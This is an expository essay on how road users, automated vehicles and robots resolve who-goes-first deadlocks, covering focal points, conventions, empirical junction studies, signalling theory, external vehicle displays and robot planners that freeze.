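The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. In one informal experiment from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize if their partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so a random pair would have matched about three times in four. Heads is no better than tails, but people could guess that others would think of it first. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

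Drivers at a crossing need an order of passage that stands out to all of them. In Schelling's example, a bystander steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority and may favour some drivers over others. But even the drivers who wait longest do better than they would in the jam, so they follow the directions.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a town where the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the connection, one person had to ring back while the other waited. If both rang or both waited, they stayed disconnected. The residents came to expect the original caller to ring back.

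On Lewis's account, a regularity is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and wants to follow it because the others do, but would have followed an alternative if everyone else had. This must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. "Left before right" would work as well as "right before left", provided all drivers follow the same rule.

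Animals also seem to settle priority by rules, without reasoning about them. John Maynard Smith described a strategy he called "bourgeois", in which an animal fights if it owns the territory and retreats if it is the intruder. This strategy can be stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders, because an intruder that refuses to retreat risks being injured in a fight with the owner.

In 1978 Nick Davies reported an experiment with speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight. The resident usually drove off an intruder within seconds. But when Davies got two males to settle in the same patch without noticing each other, each behaved like the resident and the contest lasted far longer. Later researchers disputed whether residents win by convention or because they are more aggressive.

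For drivers, the equivalent strategy is to go if you are on the right and yield if you are on the left. With the payoffs of the crossing game, a driver who meets someone following this rule can expect the following:

| Strategy | When on the right | When on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always go | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Always yield | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The rule-follower does best, so the rule is stable once everyone uses it.

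A traffic light can give one agent priority when nothing else distinguishes the two. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which players act on signals from a shared source and no player can gain by ignoring a signal as long as the others follow theirs. Suppose a light at the crossing shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse otherwise. As before, A does best to go if B will stop and to yield if B will go. So as long as B obeys the light, A does best to obey it too, whichever colour A sees, even without police or fines.

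Each driver again gets −0.5 on average, compared with −1.98 when they randomised separately. The light is as random as their own choices were, but one coin toss now decides for both. If the light loses power, they are back in the original game.

### How sure the drivers have to be

For a norm to settle the order, both drivers must know it, see the same relevant facts, and expect each other to comply.

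Suppose B's driver is visiting from Britain and doesn't know the right-before-left rule. A yields, B sees no reason to go first, and both wait. If A's driver is the visitor, A may set off just as B does. Even if both know the rule, B may notice A's foreign number plate and hold back to be safe.

The crossing game shows how sure B needs to be. Let *q* be the probability that A yields as the rule requires. B can then expect:

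- going: −100(1 − *q*)
- yielding: −2*q* − (1 − *q*) = −1 − *q*

Going is better only if *q* is above 99/101, or about 98%, so a slight doubt is enough to make B, the driver with priority, wait. A, who has to yield, would go only if just as sure that B would wait. If both drivers lose some trust in the rule, B therefore starts waiting and A keeps waiting. A crossing where people only half trust the rule would have more standstills than crashes.

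Compliance on real roads is often far below 98%. In preliminary results from observations at 25 crossings in Swedish cities, *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* found that 30% of drivers did not yield to cyclists even where signs and markings required it. But a driver who slows down is much more likely than average to yield. The rule gives road users an initial expectation, and they can check it by watching how others move.

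### Three cars that must all give way

Rules can also fail when everybody knows and obeys them. The legal deadlock at a German T-junction involves only two ordinary rules, right before left and the duty to let oncoming traffic pass before turning left. Picture the junction from above as a capital T. Three cars arrive together:

- The car from the left wants to go straight on. The stem of the T is on its right, so it must yield to the car from the stem.
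- The car from the stem wants to turn left. It must yield to the car from the right.
- The car from the right wants to turn left into the stem. No road joins from its right, but it would cross the path of the car from the left, so it must yield to that one.

Each pair of cars has a clear order, but together the three orders require each car to yield to one of the others. If the car from the right were going straight instead, it would not have to yield to anyone and could go first.

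German traffic law has a fallback rule for unclear situations, which Imbsweiler (2019) quotes in *Kooperation im Straßenverkehr in innerstädtischen Pattsituationen*, a dissertation on how drivers cooperate in urban deadlocks. Even a driver with priority must give it up if the situation demands, but others may rely on that driver yielding only after reaching an understanding with them. The drivers therefore have to communicate, but the law doesn't specify how.

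Imbsweiler and other researchers in Karlsruhe watched one T-junction for five hours. *Drive first or yield?* (Strelau and Deml, 2025) reports that about 9% of the interactions between vehicles were legal deadlocks. Strelau and colleagues give the number of events at that junction as 33, so the 9% may represent only three cases. That is enough to show that legal deadlocks occur in ordinary traffic, but not to estimate how common they are.

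### What drivers believe about the T-junction

Strelau and Deml (2026) tested whether drivers recognise this legal deadlock. They analysed answers from 140 people, who each watched nine videos of it from the driver's seat, three from each approach. Six other videos showed junctions without a deadlock. All three cars approached at 30 km/h and began to brake 25 m from the junction. Each video ended one second before the cars stopped.

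After each video, everyone estimated how likely they were to drive first. One of the four groups answered only this question. The other three groups also had to say where the other two cars were heading, who had priority, or whether the other cars would stop.

In the group that judged priority, only 6% of answers recognised that nobody had it. The rest mostly named one of the other cars. The table omits the few "don't know" answers:

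| Participant's own approach | Car from the left has priority | Car from the right has priority | Car from the stem has priority | Nobody has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 6% (self) | 44% | 39% | 7% |
| From the right | 49% | 32% (self) | 12% | 6% |
| From the stem | 13% | 81% | 2% (self) | 4% |

Misreading the scene explains only part of this. In the group that reported where the other cars were heading, people got both directions right 77% of the time. At the end of the study, all participants saw a diagram of the deadlock with no time limit, and only 16% answered correctly. About half gave priority to the car from the right. Strelau and Deml suggest that in complicated situations drivers fall back on the rule they use most, right before left, and overlook the rule about turning left.

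Participants put their chance of driving first at 21% on average. Only one of the three cars can go first, so accurate predictions would average 33% across the three positions if some car always did. Drivers therefore seem to expect others to go first more often than those others intend to.

Recognising the deadlock did not significantly change what people said they would do. This is weak evidence, because only about 18 of the roughly 300 answers about priority (6%) were correct. But the result makes sense, since a driver who knows that nobody has priority still does not know whether to go. People who wrongly believed they had priority gave a high probability of driving first.

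The group asked to predict the other cars' behaviour rated their own chance of going first higher than the other groups did. Strelau and Deml think the question may have made this group notice that the other cars were stopping.

All of these figures measure stated intentions. No participant risked a collision, waited through a standstill, or saw how the encounter ended, so the study is better evidence of what drivers believe as they arrive than of how often they get stuck.

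### Could a shared mistake work better than the correct rule?

At this junction, the correct rules require all three drivers to wait, so a shared mistake could break the deadlock. If they all forget the left-turn rule and apply only right before left, the car from the right goes first. If they all treat the top of the T as a main road, the car from the left goes first, because it has priority over the car on the stem and over the oncoming car that wants to turn.

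Even a mistaken belief about which priority rule applies settles the order, as long as both drivers share it. If the driver from the right relies on right before left, while the driver from the left believes they are on a main road and have priority, both go. If the driver from the right believes the other is on a main road, while the driver from the left relies on right before left, both wait.

The answers in the table suggest that drivers make different mistakes depending on where they approach from. Drivers approaching from the left or the stem most often believed that the car from the right had priority, while those approaching from the right most often believed that the car from the left did. Three drivers with these beliefs, one on each approach, would all wait for someone else.

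Suppose three drivers form their beliefs independently, with the probabilities in the table. By a rough calculation that is not in the study, exactly one of them thinks it is their turn in about 35% of cases, nobody does in about 63%, and at least two do in the remaining 3% or so. If everyone understood the rules, nobody would ever think they had priority. The mistaken beliefs are therefore more useful than the correct one, but they still leave most groups without a driver who feels entitled to go.

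The main obstacle is that people give priority to others more readily than they claim it. Drivers from the stem gave priority to the car from the right in 81% of answers, but drivers from the right claimed it in only 32%. If they claimed it as often as drivers from the stem gave it to them, exactly one driver would expect to go first in about 76% of cases.

Strelau and Deml recommend that an automated car coming from the right should slow down but keep rolling and try to go first, because people most often expect that car to go. This amounts to choosing a focal point. They based this advice on what drivers said and have not tested it with automated cars.

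### Who goes first in practice

The three video studies in *Drive first or yield?*, with 34, 34 and 30 participants, produced similarly low estimates, averaging between 19% and 24%. Drivers were least willing to go first from the stem, averaging 10% to 12% in each study, possibly because they thought the road across the top had priority. The left and right approaches showed no consistent order. People gave 30% from the right and 17% from the left in the first study, but 27% and 32% in the second. The larger 2026 study found that drivers were most willing to go first from the right.

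Different house fronts, objects on the pavement, up to 80 pedestrians and most kinds of extra traffic made no significant difference to whether people went first, although Strelau and Deml had expected people to hold back more in busier surroundings. The exception was a car crossing the junction directly ahead of the participant, which raised the average chance of going first from 21% to 26%. They suggest that people who are unsure of the rules copy the driver in front.

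The Karlsruhe researchers also studied implicit communication, classing braking or stopping as defensive and accelerating or maintaining speed as offensive. At a narrow passage where neither side had priority, offensive driving could override "first come, first served". Drivers who arrived second but went first had mostly driven offensively, while those who arrived first but went second had mostly driven defensively.

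Researchers staged deadlocks at a T-junction and at a narrow passage, using real cars on a practice ground. *Cooperation behaviour of road users in t-intersections during deadlock situations* (Imbsweiler, Ruesch and colleagues, 2018) describes the T-junction experiment, which had 20 participants. The narrow-passage experiment had 22. In both, experimenters drove the other cars according to a script.

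At the narrow passage, participants went first in 75% to 83% of runs when the oncoming driver was defensive, and in 9% to 35% when the driver was offensive. At the T-junction, the two ranges overlapped, with 5% to 74% for defensive scripts and 8% to 56% for offensive ones. In one defensive script, both other cars stopped and one flashed its headlights, and participants went first 58% of the time. When both cars stopped but neither flashed, participants went first 5% of the time. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few participants, but the difference is large and suggests that two stopped cars did not make it clear whose turn it was.

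Participants' preferences also differed between the two situations. At the narrow passage, they felt safest when the other driver braked, flashed and let them go first, but at the T-junction they felt more confident going second or third. Imbsweiler and colleagues attributed this to complexity, since a driver at the T-junction has to watch two roads and two other cars.

In the later video studies, adding traffic and pedestrians had little effect, which is evidence against a broad version of this explanation. The number of drivers who have to wait may matter more. If a driver is 90% sure that each of the others will wait, they can be 90% sure that going first is safe at the narrow passage, where only one other driver has to wait. At the T-junction, where two others have to wait, this falls to 81% if their choices are independent.

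Another possible reason is that drivers at the T-junction often believe someone else has priority, whereas at the narrow passage no rule favours the other driver. Participants' own signals at the T-junction fit this explanation. They signalled explicitly in only 42 of 240 runs, and half of those signals went to the driver on their right, who already had priority under the right-before-left rule.

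### When custom overrides the law

Drivers often depart from a priority rule even when it gives a clear answer. At a four-way crossing in Karlsruhe, Imbsweiler could tell who had priority in 94 encounters, and the driver with priority went first in only 44 of them. In 33 of the other 50, that driver slowed down or stopped, as if to yield. In 14, another driver went first without having priority, and in three, the driver with priority signalled for someone else to go.

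De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues compared two similar four-way junctions in Belgium, observing each for 30 hours in 2011 (*Behavioural analysis of vehicle interactions at priority-controlled and right-hand priority intersections*). Drivers broke the priority rule in 8% of interactions at the junction where signs gave one road priority, and in 27% at the one where they had to give way to the right.

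At the right-hand junction, one road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other, and drivers treated the busier road as a main road although legally it was not. The study's counts imply that drivers broke the priority rule in 46 of 115 interactions (40%) when the car from the quiet road had priority, but in only 8 of 86 (9%) when the car from the busy road did. Drivers therefore often followed the informal norm even when it contradicted the law, and they followed it more often when the law agreed with it.

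At both junctions, drivers were also more likely to break the rule if the car that should have yielded arrived first. At the junction with signs, this multiplied the odds of a violation by about 4.6, though only 15 violations occurred there.

An informal norm can settle the order as well as a law can, but trouble starts when two drivers follow different ones. De Ceunynck and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous. It can also cause a standstill. At the right-hand junction, when the car from the quiet road has the legal priority, the possible combinations are:

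| | Quiet-road driver follows the law | Quiet-road driver follows the custom |
|---|---|---|
| **Busy-road driver follows the law** | Quiet-road driver goes first | Both wait |
| **Busy-road driver follows the custom** | Both go | Busy-road driver goes first |

If 60% of drivers on each road followed the law and the rest followed the custom, and nobody reacted to the other driver's movement, 24% of encounters would end with both drivers waiting and another 24% with both going. Either norm would work better if everyone followed it. In practice, drivers watch each other and correct most of these mismatches. At the Belgian junctions, drivers were more likely to take priority they did not have if they held their speed, and less likely if they had come to a full stop.

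T-junctions may be especially prone to such mismatches, because the road that ends there looks like a minor road even when drivers on it legally have priority. De Ceunynck and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Johannessen in which 75% of drivers complied with the right-hand rule at four-way junctions, but 56% did at three-way junctions.

A third road user can also change who goes first. For *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings*, Nathanael and Papakostopoulos filmed a narrow junction in Athens where one street had a stop sign. In 153 episodes, a road user from that street crossed or turned ahead of a vehicle with priority. In 126 of these, the road user took the chance to go when a third party, such as a pedestrian or a turning car, was holding up that vehicle or had just done so.

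For example, a group of pedestrians crosses in front of a car on the main street. The driver at the stop sign can see that this car will not move for a few seconds, and pulls out. The pedestrians work much like a red light, since both drivers can see who has to wait.

In 80 of the 126 episodes, the vehicle with priority lost no extra time, because the third party was still in its way. In the other 46, it lost 2 to 3 seconds on average. Some road users went further by closely following another vehicle through the junction or creeping forward to keep the vehicle with priority waiting. Nathanael and Papakostopoulos observed that drivers with priority typically tolerated this only while something blocked them. As more road users tried to get through, these drivers edged forward to stop the next one. The researchers could not ask road users about their motives, so they inferred what people found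 acceptable from their movements.

The "Pittsburgh left" is a local custom in Pittsburgh. When the light turns green, a driver waiting to turn left may go before the oncoming traffic if the first oncoming driver holds back. This is technically illegal, but it lets the cars behind the turning car get moving. An oncoming driver from out of town may be unaware of the custom and set off at once, as the law allows, just as the other car starts to turn.

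## When does signalling help, and when does it mislead?

When no rule settles who goes first, one driver can tell the other. At the unmarked crossing, A's driver could wave B through. The wave takes no effort and does not commit A to waiting. Economists call messages like this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that such messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but can have a large indirect effect if people act on them.

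### Why B can believe a wave

In the crossing game, a driver gets 0 for going first, −1 for going second, −2 if both wait and −100 in a collision. Suppose driver A waves driver B through, and B believes A will wait. B then does best to go, and since B is going, A does best to wait, as promised.

*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) discusses two tests of whether a message about what the sender will do is credible. The message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the other person believed it. Under a stricter test, suggested by Robert Aumann, the message is self-signalling if the sender would want the other person to believe it only when it is true.

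A's wave passes both tests. If A intends to wait, A wants B to go, because −1 is better than −2. If A intends to go, the worst outcome for A is that B goes too.

In Chicken, the wave fails the stricter test. A driver who intends to yield would still prefer the other to yield, and so would rather look determined to go. Since every player wants to look determined, a driver who hears "I'm going" learns nothing about what the other will do.

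A message can also fail because the receiver ignores it. If B ignores A's waves, A may as well wave at random, and then B is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin accept that this equilibrium is possible but consider it absurd for people who share a language. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the sender would want them to believe it.

### One round of messages

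Talking works less well if both drivers do it at once, because both may say "after you" or both may say "I'm going". *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analyses this problem for two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. In the model, which Crawford (1998) sets out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, both firms announce their plans simultaneously. If the plans are compatible, the firms carry them out. Otherwise they choose as if they had never spoken.

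With the payoffs of the crossing game, drivers who have not spoken expect −1.98 each. Let *r* be the probability that the other driver says "I'm going". The two messages are then worth:

- "I'm going": −1.98*r*
- "After you": −1 × *r* − 1.98 × (1 − *r*) = 0.98*r* − 1.98

These are equal when *r* is about 0.67, which gives the following results:

| Messages | Probability |
|---|---|
| One "I'm going" and one "after you" | 44% |
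| Both "I'm going" | 45% |
| Both "after you" | 11% |

Exchanging messages lets the drivers settle who goes first in 44% of encounters. Without messages, exactly one driver goes in just under 4% of encounters. The messages raise each driver's expected payoff from −1.98 to −1.32.

By the same calculation, two rounds of signalling settle the order in 62% of encounters and three in 66%, with almost no improvement after that. A driver who will get another chance to speak has less reason to give way now, so in the first of three rounds each says "I'm going" 94% of the time. However many rounds there are, neither driver can expect a payoff better than −1, which is what a driver gets by letting the other go first.

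Farrell showed that such talk cannot achieve complete coordination if the agents' interests conflict even slightly. If A and B did not care who went first, each could choose a message by tossing a coin, and a few rounds would nearly always settle the order. The language models at the philosophers' table had no obvious conflict of interest, which may be why three rounds of messages eliminated their deadlocks.

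Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's result depends on the special assumption that a firm staying out is better off if the other enters than if neither does. This assumption holds for a driver who yields at the crossing but not for one who yields in Chicken.

It would be simpler if only one driver could send a message. A would say "I'm going" and B would wait. But they would still have to settle who speaks. Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, studied a related model where each firm knows something the other does not, and found that talk can lead to an efficient outcome in every case and that speaking in turn makes more efficient outcomes possible than speaking at the same time.

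Two-way messages work better than one-way messages when both players need to take the same action. *Communication in coordination games* (1992) reports experiments in which some players gained most if both took the same risky action. They always did so when both could send messages, but not always when only one could. These players needed reassurance that they would act alike, whereas drivers at a crossing have to act differently.

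### When the sender gains by lying

Neither driver at the crossing gains by lying about what they are about to do. But on the single-track road, each driver wants the other to reverse, even one who would give in after a few seconds. "I'm late for a flight" would be useful to know if it were true, but any driver would benefit from being believed, so the other has little reason to believe it. Baliga and Morris prove that if the listener has only two options, and every kind of speaker wants the listener to choose the same one, talk conveys nothing. Waiting does reveal urgency, as in the war of attrition.

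In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024) argue that useful signalling can emerge among selfish drivers. They simulated a driver joining a lane ahead of another driver who might be distracted or unwilling to let them in. Both did better on average when the driver already in the lane signalled. When the drivers knew little about each other, signals reduced crashes by about 36% but increased near misses by about 17%, apparently because the joining driver took more small risks.

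Each set of runs had only about a dozen crashes, so the reduction amounts to a handful. The model also fixed how often drivers signalled that they were willing, at 80% of the time for cooperative drivers and 20% for uncooperative ones. The results therefore show that selfish drivers can benefit from mostly honest signals, but not that they would choose to be honest.

### How often road users signal

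Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. They recorded 701 interactions in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. The totals across the six sites were:

| Signal | Times seen | Interactions with data |
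|---|---|---|
| Horn | 0 | 697 |
| Flash of the headlights | 2 | 697 |
| Hand gesture by the driver | 19 | 475 |
| Hand gesture by the pedestrian | 38 | 700 |

Lee and colleagues attribute these low numbers to people relying on how others move. About half of the pedestrians they questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had not used any information from the driver. Eye contact is missing from the table because the observers could not judge it reliably.

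Explicit signals may still be useful in a deadlock. If one interaction in 20 were a near-tie, and people signalled in half of those and never otherwise, only 2.5% of all interactions would include a signal. All six sites had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and the researchers avoided rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit communication at lower speeds, at short distances and in deadlocks.

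### What a flash of the headlights means

Farrell and Rabin joke that Greek can confuse American visitors because the word for "yes" sounds like "no". Headlights pose a similar problem. According to Britain's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a flash means only "I am here", and drivers should never assume that it invites them to proceed. Most drivers seem to read it as exactly that. Youssef, Plant and Waterson (2023), in *Narrow Passage Interactions*, surveyed 243 British drivers about meeting an oncoming car where only one can pass, and 93% took a flash to mean that the other driver was giving way. (One of the study's tables calls this item "stopping & flashing lights", so the figure may be too high for a car that flashes while still moving.)

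The two meanings can cause opposite failures. If A flashes to warn that it is coming through and B takes this as an invitation, both go. If A flashes to let B through but B takes this as the official warning, both may wait.

At the crossing, a driver had to be about 98% sure that the other would wait before it made sense to go. Suppose 93% of drivers who flash mean "after you" and the rest mean "I'm coming through". A flash alone would make the driver only 93% sure, which is not enough. But if 90% of the first group also brake visibly, and only 10% of the second group do, a driver who sees both a flash and braking can be more than 99% sure that the other will wait. These numbers are invented, but they show why a signal is much more useful when the car's movement agrees with it.

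A flash can also reach the wrong person. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a driver who flashes near a narrow side road. Another driver pulls out of the side road, and Emily, who is approaching parked cars, has to brake hard. The flash could have been for either of them, and the driver who flashed may not have been able to see both.

### Displays on automated cars

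An automated car may have nobody at the wheel to wave or make eye contact, so researchers have tried displays on the outside of the car. Michael Rettenmaier and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested these displays in a driving simulator. They used places where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one car and the law does not say who goes first.

In *Passing through the bottleneck*, Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues (2019) tested a display on the front of the car and a laser projection with 46 drivers. The drivers got through faster with these signals than without. In *After you?!*, Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020) then developed a new display using a survey and tested it on 43 drivers. Those who saw the display got through faster and crashed less often than a group who didn't.

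Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, compared the display with sideways movement. The display showed an animated arrow between two lines representing the road, in green if the automated car was yielding and orange if it was insisting on going first. The car could also move one metre towards the edge of the road to yield, or towards the centre to insist. It always braked to yield and kept its speed to insist.

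Each of the 31 participants met all eight combinations three times. When the automated car yielded, participants got through fastest if it used both the display and the sideways movement. The display alone came second, the sideways movement alone third, and braking alone last. The order was the same at all three encounters, though people got faster each time. There were a few crashes when the car did not yield, but none of them happened when it moved sideways, with or without the display.

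Braking is hard to see from straight ahead because it barely changes the car's apparent size. By a rough calculation, a car 1.8 m wide looks about 2 degrees wide from 50 m away. Braking at 2 m/s² for one second leaves it one metre further away than it would have been, so it looks only about 0.04 degrees narrower. Moving one metre sideways shifts it by about 1.1 degrees, nearly 30 times as much. But at 30 km/h, the sideways movement took more than a second, while the display changed at once.

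The signal often came too late to prevent unnecessary braking. Rettenmaier and Bengler timed it to leave participants just enough time to react and brake comfortably, but in about half of the encounters they analysed, the participant had braked before it appeared. They recommend signalling earlier. If the other driver brakes even before the earlier signal, they suggest the automated car could go first.

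### When the signal changes

At the end of the experiment, participants met an automated car that began to yield and then drove on. This time only the automated car's side of the road was blocked, so the human driver had priority. The automated car began to yield 50 m before the narrow section, showing a green arrow and moving towards the edge. At 30 m, it stopped detecting the oncoming driver, switched to orange, moved back and continued.

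Fifteen of the 31 participants crashed, although all of them said they had noticed the change. According to Rettenmaier and Bengler, they theoretically had enough time to avoid crashing. In similar tests in the two researchers' earlier studies, the crash rates were 95% with a display and 97% when the car signalled only by moving. Combining the two signals may have helped, but these rates come from separate experiments with different participants.

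The crash rates do not predict what would happen on a real road, because the simulated automated car did not respond to the human driver once it had signalled. But people who see a yielding signal may commit to going within a second or two, and a correction then comes too late for many. The simulated drivers of Schumann and colleagues had the same trouble with a false yielding signal.

In the 2020 study, drivers who had experienced a reversal also took longer to get through in later encounters and rated the display as less acceptable and less useful. This caution may protect them from another faulty signal, but it makes them more likely to wait when a signal is genuine.

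### Movement designed to be read

The 97% crash rate shows that people can trust a movement as readily as a display, and be misled just as badly. Movement has the advantage that drivers already know how to read much of it. In the survey by Youssef and colleagues, 84% of drivers took pulling in as a sign of giving way, and 81% took staying in the centre as a sign of going first. Stopping was also read as giving way by 81% of drivers, but only 48% read slowing down without stopping that way.

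Miller, Leitner, Kraus and Baumann (2022), whose work Youssef and colleagues discuss, showed people videos of an oncoming car at a narrow passage. Viewers recognised the car's intention faster from sideways movement than from changes in speed. They preferred early signals but took longer to interpret them, especially when the only clue was speed. They interpreted early sideways movement as quickly as late braking. Sideways movement is easier to read partly because pulling in is itself part of letting someone pass, while a car may slow down for many reasons.

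When the car's sideways movement and speed gave conflicting signals, for instance when it slowed down while moving to the centre, people found it unclear whether it would yield. An automated car that brakes early to give way but stays in the middle of the road could cause this confusion.

The meaning of a sideways movement can also be less obvious outside a narrow passage. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* describes a video study in which pedestrians held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The signal worked better when the car moved towards the pedestrian to yield and away to continue than when it did the reverse. This may be surprising, since moving away leaves the pedestrian more room.

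In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario*, Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) had 24 people drive their own cars towards a narrow passage and meet a car that only appeared to be automated. An external display on that car signalled that it was accelerating or decelerating. These signals affected whether participants yielded or went first, which suggests that the effects found in simulators also occur in real driving.

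### Messages between vehicles

A display on the outside of an automated car, like a headlight flash, is visible to everyone nearby, so the wrong driver may act on it. *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information* addresses this problem in narrow passages where several vehicles meet. A message on the intended driver's dashboard avoids the problem and works even if something blocks the view. But it requires a radio link between the vehicles, and drivers may not fully trust a message they cannot see coming from the other car. The proposed method therefore shows the message in both places at the same time.

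Two automated cars can exchange messages without a human interpreting them. This prevents misreadings, but both cars could still offer to yield at the same moment. They would then need a rule to break the tie, such as letting the car with the lower identification number go first.

Messages can also get lost. If A's offer to yield is lost, both cars wait and A can try again, but if A's announcement that it is going is lost, both may go. A should therefore wait for a reply before acting on its claim to go first, while B can act on an offer to yield as soon as it arrives.

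### Movement or displays?

For moving traffic, the evidence favours signalling through movement that others can easily read, with a display as a supplement. In the Munich experiments, sideways movement was enough to avoid crashes in normal encounters, and the display mainly made people decide faster. A display that contradicts the car's movement would probably be worse than no display.

The case for displays is stronger when both cars have stopped. Neither can brake any further to show that it is yielding, and both already look as if they are. A car could reverse slightly or pull in if there is room, but otherwise a clear "after you" signal may be the only new information it can give. The Munich experiments did not test whether such a signal can get two waiting drivers moving again, because their automated car always followed a script in which it either yielded or went first. They show only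 how fast people respond to a car whose action is already set.

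## How can robots and automated vehicles break a deadlock?

When two automated cars stop for each other at an otherwise empty crossing, their own software often caused the deadlock and must also resolve it. A planner, the program that chooses a robot's path and speed, typically predicts where everyone else will be, discards any path that might lead to a collision, and waits if no path is left.

### Why a careful planner freezes

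Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), and roboticists still call it the freezing robot problem. They criticised planners that predicted each person's movements as if nobody would react to the robot.

Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight for each other and will meet in three seconds. The robot could move over by 0.9 m, and would then hit the person only if they drifted at least 0.4 m towards it. If the robot can predict the person's sideways position with a standard error of 0.1 m, the risk of a collision is negligible. If the error is 0.6 m, the risk is about one in four. The risk is the same on the other side, so a planner with a 1% risk limit rejects both sides and stops the robot. A real person would probably see the robot move over and make room for it, but the prediction doesn't account for this.

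Crowds make the problem worse. If each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of blocking a path, the path stays clear only 35% of the time. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each individual would not be enough, because a dense crowd may contain no gap until people make one for whoever is approaching. They proposed predicting everyone's paths jointly, including the robot's.

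In a hallway where only one robot fits, some starting positions allow no collision-free plan unless a robot can count on the other to cooperate, for example by backing up (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Imagined Potential Games*). Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, simulated two to four robots at such a bottleneck. When each robot treated the others as fixed obstacles, the success rate was 0%.

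A robot that uses joint prediction can expect someone to make room, but it may not know who. If two robots each expect the other to make room, the prediction does not help them.

### When two safety controllers cancel out

A robot can also get stuck without predicting anything. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) studies robots with two layers of control. A goal controller pulls the robot towards its destination like a spring. A safety filter, based on control barrier functions, changes the goal controller's command only as much as needed to keep the robots a minimum distance apart.

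Suppose robots A and B have stopped face to face at exactly the minimum distance, and each robot's goal is 10 m straight ahead, behind the other robot. A's goal controller outputs a forward acceleration of 1 m/s², but the filter blocks any acceleration towards B. The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the original one. Zero acceleration differs from the original command by 1 m/s², and adding a sideways acceleration *s* would increase the difference to √(1 + *s*²). So A stands still, and B does too, for the same reason.

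Grover and colleagues proved that when two robots deadlock, both are stuck and they are always exactly the minimum distance apart. The pull of each robot's goal cancels the push from its neighbour. They also showed that deadlock occupies a vanishingly small share of all possible positions, which is why a small random nudge often breaks it. In the example, if each robot is 1 cm off the line, on opposite sides, A accelerates sideways at about 0.02 m/s² in the direction that increases the offset. The robots should then slowly slide past each other.

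But a nudge is not guaranteed to work. It can push the robots too close together, and the controller that caused the deadlock may lead them back into it. Grover and colleagues instead have the robots circle each other at the minimum distance until they have swapped places and each has a clear path to its goal. They proved that this works for two robots and extended it to three. They left four or more to future work because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements rises from 4 with three robots to 18 with four.

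The researchers tested the method in simulation and on small wheeled robots. The wheeled robots got stuck only if they started perfectly aligned, which was hard to arrange, so the researchers placed them in a deadlock at the start. The experiment shows that the method can get robots out of a deadlock, but not how often deadlocks would occur. The method also assumes that both robots use it and turn in the same direction. Later work on such controllers includes *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), which presents a general framework for robots without a central controller.

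### A robot that cannot stay undecided

Naomi Leonard, Anastasia Bizyaeva and Alessio Franci helped develop a different approach, nonlinear opinion dynamics, which gives a robot a preference between its options. When a decision is urgent, a neutral preference becomes unstable, so the robot starts to favor one option. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to a robot that has to pass people on the left or the right.

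The robot's opinion is a number *z*. It is positive if the robot prefers to pass on its left, negative if it prefers its right, and zero if it is neutral. The opinion changes as follows:

rate of change of *z* = −*dz* + *u* tanh(*αz* + *γh* + *b*)

- *d* is the rate at which an opinion fades if nothing sustains it.
- *u* is attention, which rises as a person approaches.
- *α* is how strongly the opinion reinforces itself.
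- *h* describes which way the person is heading, and *γ* is the weight the robot gives to this.
- *b* is any built-in bias towards one side.

The function tanh is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 or −1 when the input is large.

Now let a person walk straight at an unbiased robot, so that *h* and *b* are both zero. While *z* is small, tanh(*αz*) is about *αz*, and the equation becomes:

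rate of change of *z* = (*αu* − *d*)*z*

If *αu* is less than *d*, any small opinion fades and the robot stays neutral. Above the critical attention *u* = *d*/*α*, the neutral state is unstable and any small opinion grows exponentially. The robot then has two equally strong stable opinions, one for each side. Mathematicians call this split a pitchfork bifurcation.

An opinion of exactly zero would still stay at zero, but a real robot's sensors and motors always add some noise. The equation amplifies the resulting deviation from zero, so the robot can choose a side without any evidence that left is better than right.

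How long it takes is another matter. In the head-on trials, *d* was 0.5 and *α* was 0.1, so the critical attention was 5. The table shows how long an opinion of 0.001 would then take to grow to 1, which is enough to turn the robot most of the way:

| Attention | Growth rate per second | Time to form an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | never |
| 6 | 0.1 | 69 seconds |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14 seconds |
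| 20 | 1.5 | 4.6 seconds |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.7 seconds |

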